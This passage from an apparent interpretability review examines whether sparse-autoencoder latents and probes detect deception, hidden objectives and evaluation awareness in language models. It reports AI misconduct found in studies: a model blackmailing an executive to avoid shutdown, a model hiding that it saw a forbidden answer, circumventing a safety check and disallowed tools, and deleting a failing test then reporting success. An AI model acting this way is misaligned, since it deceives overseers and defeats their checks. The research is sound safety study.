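The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A component with 6% to 7% of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length, so the rescaling strengthened it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the component has far more influence for its size than the remainder, but not how the two compare at their normal strengths.

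This evidence may also be circular. The lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model will say, so it isn't surprising that they affect its choice of word. A second experiment is less open to this objection because it tests a step that the model never states. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. On 90 prompts of this type, swapping the J-space component of the unstated step changed the top answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the concept's J-space representation, that rate fell to 6%.

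Other tests removed the component instead of enlarging it, so they don't depend on the rescaling. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to produce next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on tasks such as classifying sentiment hardly changed.

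That second result also shows that the larger remainder affects what the model does. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, but continued it in Spanish when asked to carry on. Information outside the J-space component evidently can guide fluent, routine behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations* warns that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might work the same way.

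One experiment tested evaluation awareness directly, by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an AI system with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The researchers removed the lens directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations, including "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 responses to 13. At least in this scenario, recognising the test affected the model's behaviour through a small number of directions within a component that holds little of the variance.

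None of the swap experiments used SAE reconstructions, so they don't test whether a dictionary keeps the J-space component. We can't tell from the unexplained fraction either. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the J-space component accounts for at most 10%, that component could be entirely in the error or entirely in the reconstruction.

Sparse dictionaries capture at least some of the J-space component. The report also found that a small fraction of SAE latents point along J-space directions, and that later layers amplify these latents more strongly than others. The latents furthest from the J-space mostly track syntax and similar bookkeeping. The J-space component also has relatively few active directions at a time, which should suit a sparse dictionary. But the squared error used in training gives no extra weight to influential directions, so an influential direction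 with a small magnitude may still be too small to get a latent.

### Live and quiet directions

One response is to measure influence directly and take it into account before training. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) start from J, the same averaged matrix that underlies the Jacobian lens, but use it to divide up the whole activation space. A singular value decomposition of J gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly changes along them affect the final layer. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 dimensions, they classed the 1,536 directions with the strongest effect as "live" and the other 768 as "quiet".

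They then discarded the quiet part of each activation. The remaining live part did better than the full activation on the SAEBench tests, which measure how well concepts can be detected from a limited number of values. Training dictionaries on the live part was less successful. Using only the live part slightly improved the results of their new type of dictionary when the test allowed very few latents, but gave no apparent improvement when it allowed more.

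These results suggest that much of what the quiet directions contain is of little use for detecting common concepts. They don't show that an audit can safely skip them. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues stress that "quiet" is a relative term and such directions may still carry meaning or matter in particular contexts.

The averaging is one reason for caution, because opposite effects in different texts can cancel out, as in the earlier example of latents whose signs reverse between transcripts. Rare uses are also easy to miss. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues estimated J from 1,000 prompts of at most 64 tokens, so a direction that matters only late in a long agent task would barely affect the estimate.

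Even so, the same split would make figures for reconstruction error more informative. An auditor could report the size of J(x − x̂) alongside the size of the error itself. A dictionary whose error lay mostly in quiet directions would probably lose less of what affects the output than one with an equally large error in live directions. In a safety audit, it would make sense to estimate J on transcripts like those being audited.

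The error can also carry behaviour that an auditor believes is under control. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) used deliberate optimisation to restore behaviour that fixing selected latents had suppressed. In their safety-related test, the restored behaviour depended mainly on the reconstruction error. This is not evidence that models route behaviour through the error without such optimisation.

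## Whether raw activations reveal deception that dictionary latents miss

If the signs of deception are mainly in the reconstruction error, a detector that uses the whole activation should be more accurate than one that uses only the latents. Researchers can test this by training two linear probes on the same labelled examples, giving one the raw activations and the other the latents.

### The three-way probe test

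The test needs a dictionary and labelled examples of deceptive and honest behaviour. For each example, researchers collect the raw activation x, the latents f(x) and the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. They train a separate probe on each of these three inputs and score the probes on new examples, usually by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one.

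If information about deception exists only in the error, the probe on the raw activation will do better than the probe on the latents. A good score from a probe on the error alone is much weaker evidence that the latents miss something, because they may contain the same information. Suppose a variable adds a length of 3 along some direction whenever the model lies, and the dictionary has an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5. By Dorrell's analysis, a latent for this variable has a value of 2.5 and leaves 0.5 in the error. Either the latent or the error could then be used to find every lie.

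By contrast, any latents for the weak graded variable from the earlier calculation would almost never fire. A probe on the latents would therefore nearly always lack a signal to detect, while probes on the activation or the error could read the variable.

| Raw activation | Latents | Error | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Poor | The latents hold the signal |
| Good | Good | Good | The latents and the error both hold it |
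| Good | Poor | Good | The signal is mainly in the error |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The signal needs both parts together, or the probes had too little data |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | There is no linear signal at this layer and token |

A gap between the probe on the raw activation and the probe on the latents can have other causes. A dictionary may have 131,072 latents, while the activation has only a few thousand entries, and a probe with that many inputs can overfit when examples are few. Researchers often avoid this by giving the probe only the most promising latents, but then it loses whatever the other latents contain. A fourth probe, on the reconstruction x̂, avoids both problems because it has as many inputs as the raw probe and leaves out only the error.

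Researchers can also split an existing probe without retraining it. If w is the probe's weight vector, then

w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

so they can work out how much of the difference in score between deceptive and honest examples comes from each term.

A linear probe on the latents can sometimes outperform one on the raw activations x, because the encoder is nonlinear and the latents may capture a combination of variables that a linear probe on x can't read. Comparing the two probes tests only part of what the dictionary leaves unexplained, because a probe on all the latents can use dense latents that nobody has explained. If its success depended on those, it wouldn't help an auditor who reads labels. Repeating the comparison without the dense latents would show whether it did.

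### Board games, where researchers know what to look for

Nobody has a complete list of what a model trained on ordinary text represents, so when a dictionary has no latent for a concept, the model may not represent that concept either. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using small models trained only on transcripts of chess and Othello. The chess model learned from the move lists of 16 million human games, which included no board positions. It still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read from its activations which piece is on which square. That gives 768 known variables, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

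Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 dictionaries for each game and scored them on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage tests single latents. For each variable, the researchers took the F1 score of the latent that worked best as an on/off detector, then averaged these scores over all the variables. Board reconstruction uses latents in combination. The researchers identified every latent that indicated some piece placement with at least 95% precision, predicted each placement for which at least one of these latents was active, and compared the result with the real board.

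The best scores were:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary for the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Chess coverage is 0.48 for the dictionaries and 0.98 for linear probes, but much of the gap closes when several latents can contribute. The latents therefore contain most of the information, rather than half of it, without having one latent per fact. For example, a latent that fires on a common arrangement of pieces reliably indicates each piece in it, but stays off in other positions where the same piece is present.

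Karvonen and colleagues take the remaining shortfall as a sign that dictionaries don't capture everything in the activations. They may be right, but their rule for combining latents is crude, and a probe trained on all the latents might recover more of the board. Unlike the dictionaries, the linear probes were also trained on labelled boards.

The experiment also shows that the standard scores are a poor measure of such gaps. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored no better than those with 4,096 on sparsity and the effect on the model's predictions, but they did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

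It isn't clear how far these results carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the features of an Othello model are far denser than those of language models, and that they become active more often as the game goes on. This is to be expected, since many facts about a board are true at once and some, such as the position of an unmoved pawn, can last the whole game. The board-game results may therefore be a better guide to lasting states, such as a persona or a belief about being tested, than to an isolated lie.

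### Text classification in five conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison of SAE probes with raw-activation probes on language models. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They worked mostly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, from dictionaries with up to a million latents. The raw-activation probes ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks.

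They mainly wanted to know whether SAE probes help someone who already has the ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. When the validation data might not resemble the test data, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
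|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted text | Eight tasks, some with translated or altered test text | Often worse than logistic regression |

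This is a poor result for SAE probes, but it doesn't show where the missing information is. A probe on 128 latents ignores nearly all of the dictionary, and scores rose when the researchers allowed more latents or used less sparse dictionaries. Some of the shortfall therefore probably comes from selecting latents rather than from the reconstruction error.

One failure on shifted text clearly came from the latent itself. A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. An auditor who had checked this latent only on English text would have had good reason to trust its label.

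Kantamneni and colleagues also discuss two studies more favourable to SAE probes. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum strength over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when both kinds of probe used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use all the tokens. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported that SAE probes won on safety-relevant datasets when they could use every latent, but the raw-activation probes in that comparison again used only a single token.

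*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, warns that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

### Harmful intent and the reconstruction probe

Smith and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who argued for penalising dense latents, also ran the experiment closest to the three-way test. They trained probes on the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests, and wrapped some prompts in harmless instructions, such as asking how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training.

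The input made a large difference:

- Probes on the raw activation were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Probes on a single latent could not even fit the training data.
- Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Probes on the reconstruction were also significantly worse than raw probes on the unfamiliar prompts.

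The last result matters most to this question because the only change to the input was removing the error. Smith and colleagues conclude that the dictionary seems to discard information relevant to harmful intent. The comparison didn't require choosing a subset of latents, so the main objection to the results of Kantamneni and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

Part of the problem was the dictionary's training text, which included no replies from the chat model. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half of the gap between probes on its latents and probes on raw activations. This fits the earlier evidence that dictionaries leave more of the activations unexplained on unfamiliar text, and it suggests that auditors can recover some of the loss without a new method.

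It is less clear what the discarded information was. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single variable for harmful intent. If so, a good probe would be combining many concepts, and the error might contain small pieces of each. Harmful intent is also a property of the user's request, and a model could detect it well while representing its own intentions differently.

The 20-latent probes looked fine on prompts that resembled their training data, and their weakness showed only on prompts that differed from it. A comparison that draws its training and test examples from the same source could therefore make the latents look adequate when they are not.

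### Deception in raw activations and in latents

The usual baseline for deception itself is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes one of its methods, in which the researchers append a question asking the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in the answer "No", and apply a linear probe to the activations there. This reportedly separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

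Moustafa and colleagues found that such probes transfer badly to other kinds of lie. They trained several types of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open models for various reasons. On Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, every type averaged an AUC between 0.41 and 0.48, which is no better than guessing. New probes trained on one half of each test set and scored on the other half averaged 0.93, so the activations did contain a usable signal.

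They then compared raw activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B with latents from a dictionary of 131,072. The table gives the AUC for logistic regression trained on DolusChat and for the fresh probes.

| Test set and type of lie | DolusChat probe: raw | DolusChat probe: latents | Fresh probe: raw | Fresh probe: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game: a false claim about itself, under instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
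| Gender secret: denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice: a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge: denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Most of the scores for the DolusChat probes are near 0.5, and we can learn little about the inputs by comparing two detectors that both fail. We can learn more from the fresh probes, which averaged 0.77 with either input. Their largest drop from raw activations to latents was 0.03. If the signal for these lies had been only in the reconstruction error, the scores for latents should have fallen towards 0.5.

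Moustafa and colleagues single out the harm-pressure sets as the main exception to this near-parity because latents improved some individual scores there, but no type of probe gained more than 0.01 in AUC on either set. On the harm-pressure knowledge set, the average over all probe types fell from 0.46 to 0.42 with latents. That fall is hard to interpret, since a probe with an AUC well below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Logistic regression went from 0.35 to 0.31 on that set, so latents made its reversed ranking slightly stronger. The researchers did no significance tests, and differences this small could be due to chance.

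The near-parity is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, but it has limits. Each fresh probe was trained and tested on the same kind of lie, which is the setting where latents did best in the DeepMind experiment. The probe also read the activation after an explicit question about deception, which may have led the model to represent deception more openly than it did while lying. And the test used every latent, including any dense ones that nobody can explain.

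Most of the lies were also easy for a model to represent as lies. In the convincing game, the instructions tell the model to persuade the user of something false, and in the gender set they tell it to keep a secret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's doubt about role-play applies to both. The harm-pressure sets come closer to a lie of the model's own, but the best probe for the multiple-choice set reached only 0.61 with either input. The signal there may be nonlinear or at another layer, or the model may represent very little about deceiving anyone.

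None of the studies discussed here trained a probe on the error to detect deception, and none ran the three-way test for evaluation awareness, though other researchers may have done so. The experiment would take little extra work, because Moustafa and colleagues had already computed the latents and needed only to decode them and subtract the result from the activation to get the error.

### A dictionary without a latent for making things up

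Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for a dictionary latent for confabulation and found none. A model confabulates when it gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can't answer. This is related to strategic deception but differs from it, because the model need not recognise that its answer is wrong. An auditor might well still want a latent that marks it.

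Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 factual questions. The model refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished questions the model would refuse from those it would answer wrongly. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question, so the activation contained information that the question's wording did not.

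The dictionary had 32,768 latents, and several of them marked refusals. One fired before every refusal and made the word "As" more likely, which typically begins the model's sentences about its knowledge cutoff. When Kazei added this latent's direction to the activation on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the model's most likely first word became a refusal opening every time. The same search for latents that marked wrong answers found only latents for topics, phrasing and formatting.

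Kazei's other results suggest that this particular model may have little sign of confabulation to find. A probe for whether an answer would be correct beat the question-based classifiers by just 2.4 points, which was within the noise. Kazei's explanation is that the model attempts an answer by default, and confabulates when it does so without the fact. If so, the model would have a variable for declining to answer but no separate variable for making something up. A sign of confabulation could still be in the error, because the dictionary explained only half the variance of these activations, and Kazei warns that a signal can exist without a latent for it.

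Kazei examined a dictionary only for Qwen3-1.7B, but Llama 3.2 3B would be a better model to test. On one set of trivia questions, Llama's raw activations improved predictions of correctness by 24.9 points over the question-based classifiers, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen's. If a dictionary for Llama had no latents that predicted correctness, the 24.9-point improvement would need explaining.

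### What a probe reads and what the model uses

All of these comparisons measure decodability, or how well a classifier can read a property from the activation, not whether the model uses that property. Shi and colleagues require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour to support the claim that the model uses it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how much the latents that match a truth probe differ from those that affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a published probe that separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked a dictionary's latents in two ways. One ranking used how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's, |w·d_i|. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the latent's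 strength, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to that latent.

Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is about 20 times more than chance would give, but it leaves most of what the probe weights heavily outside the set to which the answer is most sensitive. The researchers then ablated groups of latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

- Ablating the latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54.
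- Ablating latents that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%.
- Ablating random latents flipped about 1%.

Removing the latents that only the probe weighted heavily shifted the probe's score much more than removing the shared latents did. A monitoring tool built on this probe would react to changes that hardly affect the model's answer.

This complicates any result from the three-way test. If a raw probe beats the latents, the extra accuracy may come from something in the error that accompanies lying without causing it, such as the style of the prompt. If they perform equally well, both may rely on such a cue. However, Tiwari and colleagues don't conclude that probes are useless for finding causes. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Ablating just 16 latents, chosen by how closely their directions matched the probe's and how strongly they fired, flipped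 17.6%.

Their method can't find a cause that lies in the error, because it treats the probe's score as a weighted sum of latent strengths and leaves out the term w·e. One could extend it by removing only the error's contribution to the probe:

x′ = x − (w·e / ‖w‖²) w

If the model's deceptive answers changed more than they did when an equally large random component of the error was removed, the dictionary would have missed something that the behaviour depends on. This would be stronger evidence than a difference between two AUC scores. Tiwari and colleagues studied one model at one layer. Ablating the shared latents mostly turned "True" into "False" without making the model more accurate, so the latents influence the answer, but there is no sign that removing them makes the model honest.

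### From a trained classifier to a list of labels

Even if a better experiment confirmed that latents reveal deception as well as raw activations do, a feature audit could still miss the deception. A classifier is trained on labelled examples of deception and can give a small weight to each of thousands of latents. An auditor has neither the examples nor the weights, and looks for a few latents with suspicious descriptions.

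The chess and harmful-intent results suggest that looking at one latent at a time can miss a great deal. It caused most of the shortfall in chess, although coverage and board reconstruction measure slightly different things. In the DeepMind experiment, no single latent was enough to detect harmful intent, even on the training data.

The labels given to latents can also be wrong. In Kazei's study, a latent associated with words such as "Sorry" and "Oops" fired on 97% of refusals, although the model never used those words and adding the latent's direction did not produce them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that, in a task about countries, identified Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989. Its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A probe can still use that latent because probes don't depend on labels, but an auditor searching the labels for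 Italy would have no reason to look at it.

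## What feature audits have found and missed

In a real audit, auditors have to use latents to find something that nobody has pointed out. Researchers have tested this on models with known, planted flaws. Developers have also examined latents in their own new models, with no known answer to check their findings against.

### A model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew none of this had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

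The winning teams used SAE latents, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Latents therefore contributed to a real discovery, but the game doesn't show that they would have been enough without the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The game also had no harmless models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added them to a later game for this reason, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

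An independent researcher later looked for signs of concealment in an openly released copy of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The data contained 3,573 replies that hid the objective, each paired with a reply to the same prompt that admitted it. The researcher averaged the activations over each reply and encoded the averages with a public dictionary of 65,536 latents. Of these, 43 were significantly more active when the reply hid the objective, after a strict correction for the number of latents tested.

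The difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation, so an auditor who summarised transcripts this way would have missed it. Both replies in a pair follow the same text, so if the reply makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over the whole conversation shrinks the difference to a tenth of its size.

Whether the 43 latents represent concealment is less clear. One fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that praised the question before changing the subject. Some also separated the two groups in the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, so those latents must partly reflect wording. The researcher did no steering. One of the five latents listed as passing the correction also has a p-value above the stated threshold. An auditor who saw these latents in a new model might conclude only that the model was being evasive.

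### Personas that appear when two models are compared

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated topics. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a dictionary to find out what changes inside the model when this happens. They worked at OpenAI on GPT-4o, with 2.1 million latents at the middle layer, and followed four steps:

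1. Fine-tune GPT-4o on incorrect advice about one subject, such as car maintenance.
2. Measure how much each latent's average activation rises on 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious answers.
3. Steer with each of the 1,000 latents that rose most, and keep the ten with the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten.

The most influential latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison.

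This latent also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

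The result is encouraging for personas, which seemed likely to be dense. Wang and colleagues note that many of the ten latents track properties shared by long stretches of a document, so a sparse dictionary can represent at least some lasting variables. They trained the dictionary on ordinary pretraining text, where toxic characters come and go, so it could learn a persona that lasts much longer in a chat. The same was true of the assistant latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

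Reading labels alone would have revealed much less. When the researchers ranked latents by how much they rose, only one of the ten was in the top ten and only four in the top 100. Some of the others had innocuous labels, such as "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative", and the researchers connected them to malicious behaviour by steering.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward audit. They knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and had prompts that brought it out. The fine-tuning was brief, so they could expect the misaligned persona to be one of the largest changes. They relaxed one of these conditions by ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the malicious-answer prompts. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still in the top 100. But they didn't know how to test the latents'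 causal effects without prompts that reveal the misbehaviour.

Other researchers partly reproduced the result on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They found latents for fictional villains, cruelty and psychological manipulation. Ablating ten such latents in each model made misaligned answers much less common but didn't eliminate them. The remaining misaligned answers must come from other latents, other layers or the reconstruction error.

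Many of the same latents also rose in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though usually by less. An auditor therefore needs a harmless fine-tuned model for comparison, because a rise alone may only reflect fine-tuning itself. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text yielded far fewer relevant latents than those trained on chats. OpenAI's dictionary succeeded without chat data, perhaps because it had 16 times as many latents.

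### Developers' audits of their own models

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran what it believed was the first white-box audit of an unreleased frontier model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training. They compared each latent's average activation in an early snapshot with its average in the final model. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the ten latents whose average activation rose most included several for fake or fictional content.

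One set of scenarios contained only prompts, so the rise there couldn't come from anything the model had written about being tested. Both snapshots received the same prompts, so the change must have been in the model. This is a success for latents, but it depended on human judgement. People wrote the labels for the four latents that the researchers highlighted, replacing the automatic labels. The same top-ten lists also included latents for word fragments, colons in data files and web code.

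A method that doesn't use a dictionary pointed the same way. It exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores:

amplified scores = new + α · (new − old)

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the new one, raising α meant that the amplified model's output more often stated that the scenario was a test, including in some examples where Sonnet 4.5's output had not.

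Anthropic also weakened vectors related to evaluation awareness, which made misaligned behaviour more common in some settings, especially cooperation with misuse. But even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over these models.

The comparison of snapshots found no latents for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic warns that this does not rule deception out. A latent equally active in both snapshots would not appear in the ranking. Averaging over tokens also dilutes a latent that fires strongly but rarely, so brief acts of deception would be easy to miss.

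Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, often showed unspoken awareness of being evaluated but mentioned it less often than other recent models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, which looked only at behaviour, support this. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the other two. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, saw high levels of spoken awareness in preliminary tests, so the rate depends on the scenario.

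Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two of the tools used on Opus 4.6. One was steering with contrastive vectors, which researchers compute in much the same way as persona vectors. The other was an early activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe a single activation in words. The finding about unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 is therefore, at most, partly evidence about SAE latents.

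### What the latents revealed in Claude Mythos Preview

The pipeline that flagged unusually high latent values in Mythos Preview's training transcripts found episodes worth reviewing. In one, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. In another, latents for security bypass and stealthy investigation fired while the model used an application finder to run commands that its tools didn't allow.

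Anthropic also examined two sessions in which earlier versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model's instructions barred it from reading certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It saw the answer by accident when a search was too broad, then submitted it with a widened confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious.

The timing of the latents fits this account well, and in this transcript it distinguishes the accidental search from the cover-up. No worrying latent fired during the search. Latents for cheating fired once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion fired while the model chose the interval.

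But the model had also written that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so an attentive reader of the transcript could have noticed the problem without looking at latents. Anthropic also chose these sessions because they were known cover-ups, so they show that the relevant latents can fire during real concealment, but not how often concealment happens without those latents firing.

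A third session shows how hard the latents can be to interpret. A safety check stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the check. Latents for secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text the model was writing mentioned neither. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the circumvention but didn't show that the model thought the workaround was wrong.

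### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The figures for Mythos Preview's unspoken evaluation awareness came from the activation verbalizer, not from SAE latents. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's replies and checked whether its description suggested a test. The transcripts came from automated behavioural audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke misbehaviour. The researchers had removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing.

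| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns with no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken | 83.0% |
| Turns with ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Turns with awareness, mostly unspoken | 7.6% |
| Separate conversations with no unspoken awareness | 71.3% |
| Whole investigations with some unspoken awareness | More than half |
| Turns in real coding sessions with unspoken awareness | About 0.3% (7 of 2,700) |

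Anthropic's summary gives a rate of about 29% of transcripts, which matches the count by separate conversation. Investigations often contain several conversations, and some end with a debrief that discusses testing more openly, which may inflate the rate per investigation. The low rate in real coding sessions suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report testing indiscriminately, though those sessions were less dramatic than the audits.

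Anthropic also built a linear probe for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that described a situation as a test with prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. There is no independent record of what the model represented, so we can't tell which tool was more accurate.

Weakening contrastive vectors for evaluation awareness changed behaviour in an early version of Mythos Preview, as it had in Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. These experiments suggest that representations of evaluation awareness affect behaviour, but they don't show whether the dictionary had a good latent for them.

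### A variable that the verbalizer found and the latents did not

The clearest case of a missing latent comes from a coding task in Mythos Preview's training. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model wrote nothing about grading, but on about 10% of tokens the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

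Anthropic found a latent for self-aware rule breaking that fired during the deletion, but none for awareness of a grader. It suspects the dictionary was limited, for example by being too small to have learned the relevant latent. This awareness might also have been represented by latents with other labels, or left in the reconstruction error.

The verbalizer could also have been wrong. The prompt said that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so the verbalizer might have inferred a grader from the context. Anthropic trusts the signal because it appeared on so many tokens, but inference from context could produce the same error on all of them. The researchers also didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior.

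Researchers could narrow down the explanations by running the verbalizer on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, provided that both tools read the same layer. If the descriptions still mentioned a grader, the latents would contain enough information to produce those mentions, and the problem would be the missing label. If the mentions disappeared while the rest of the description stayed accurate, the information would more likely be in the reconstruction error. Neither result would show that the verbalizer was right about the grader.

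### Labelled deception latents during a lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined latents labelled for deception. The researchers adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a faction and can win by hiding that role. They gave each model an invented transcript of a game in progress, in which the other players demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

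The researchers used the Gemma Scope dictionaries to check latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech". Most of these latents were inactive in most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably.

They then tried to prevent the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B, using another public dictionary. Across more than 100 latents with labels related to deception, neither the lowest nor the highest setting stopped the model from lying about its role. Steering a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked for at least some concepts.

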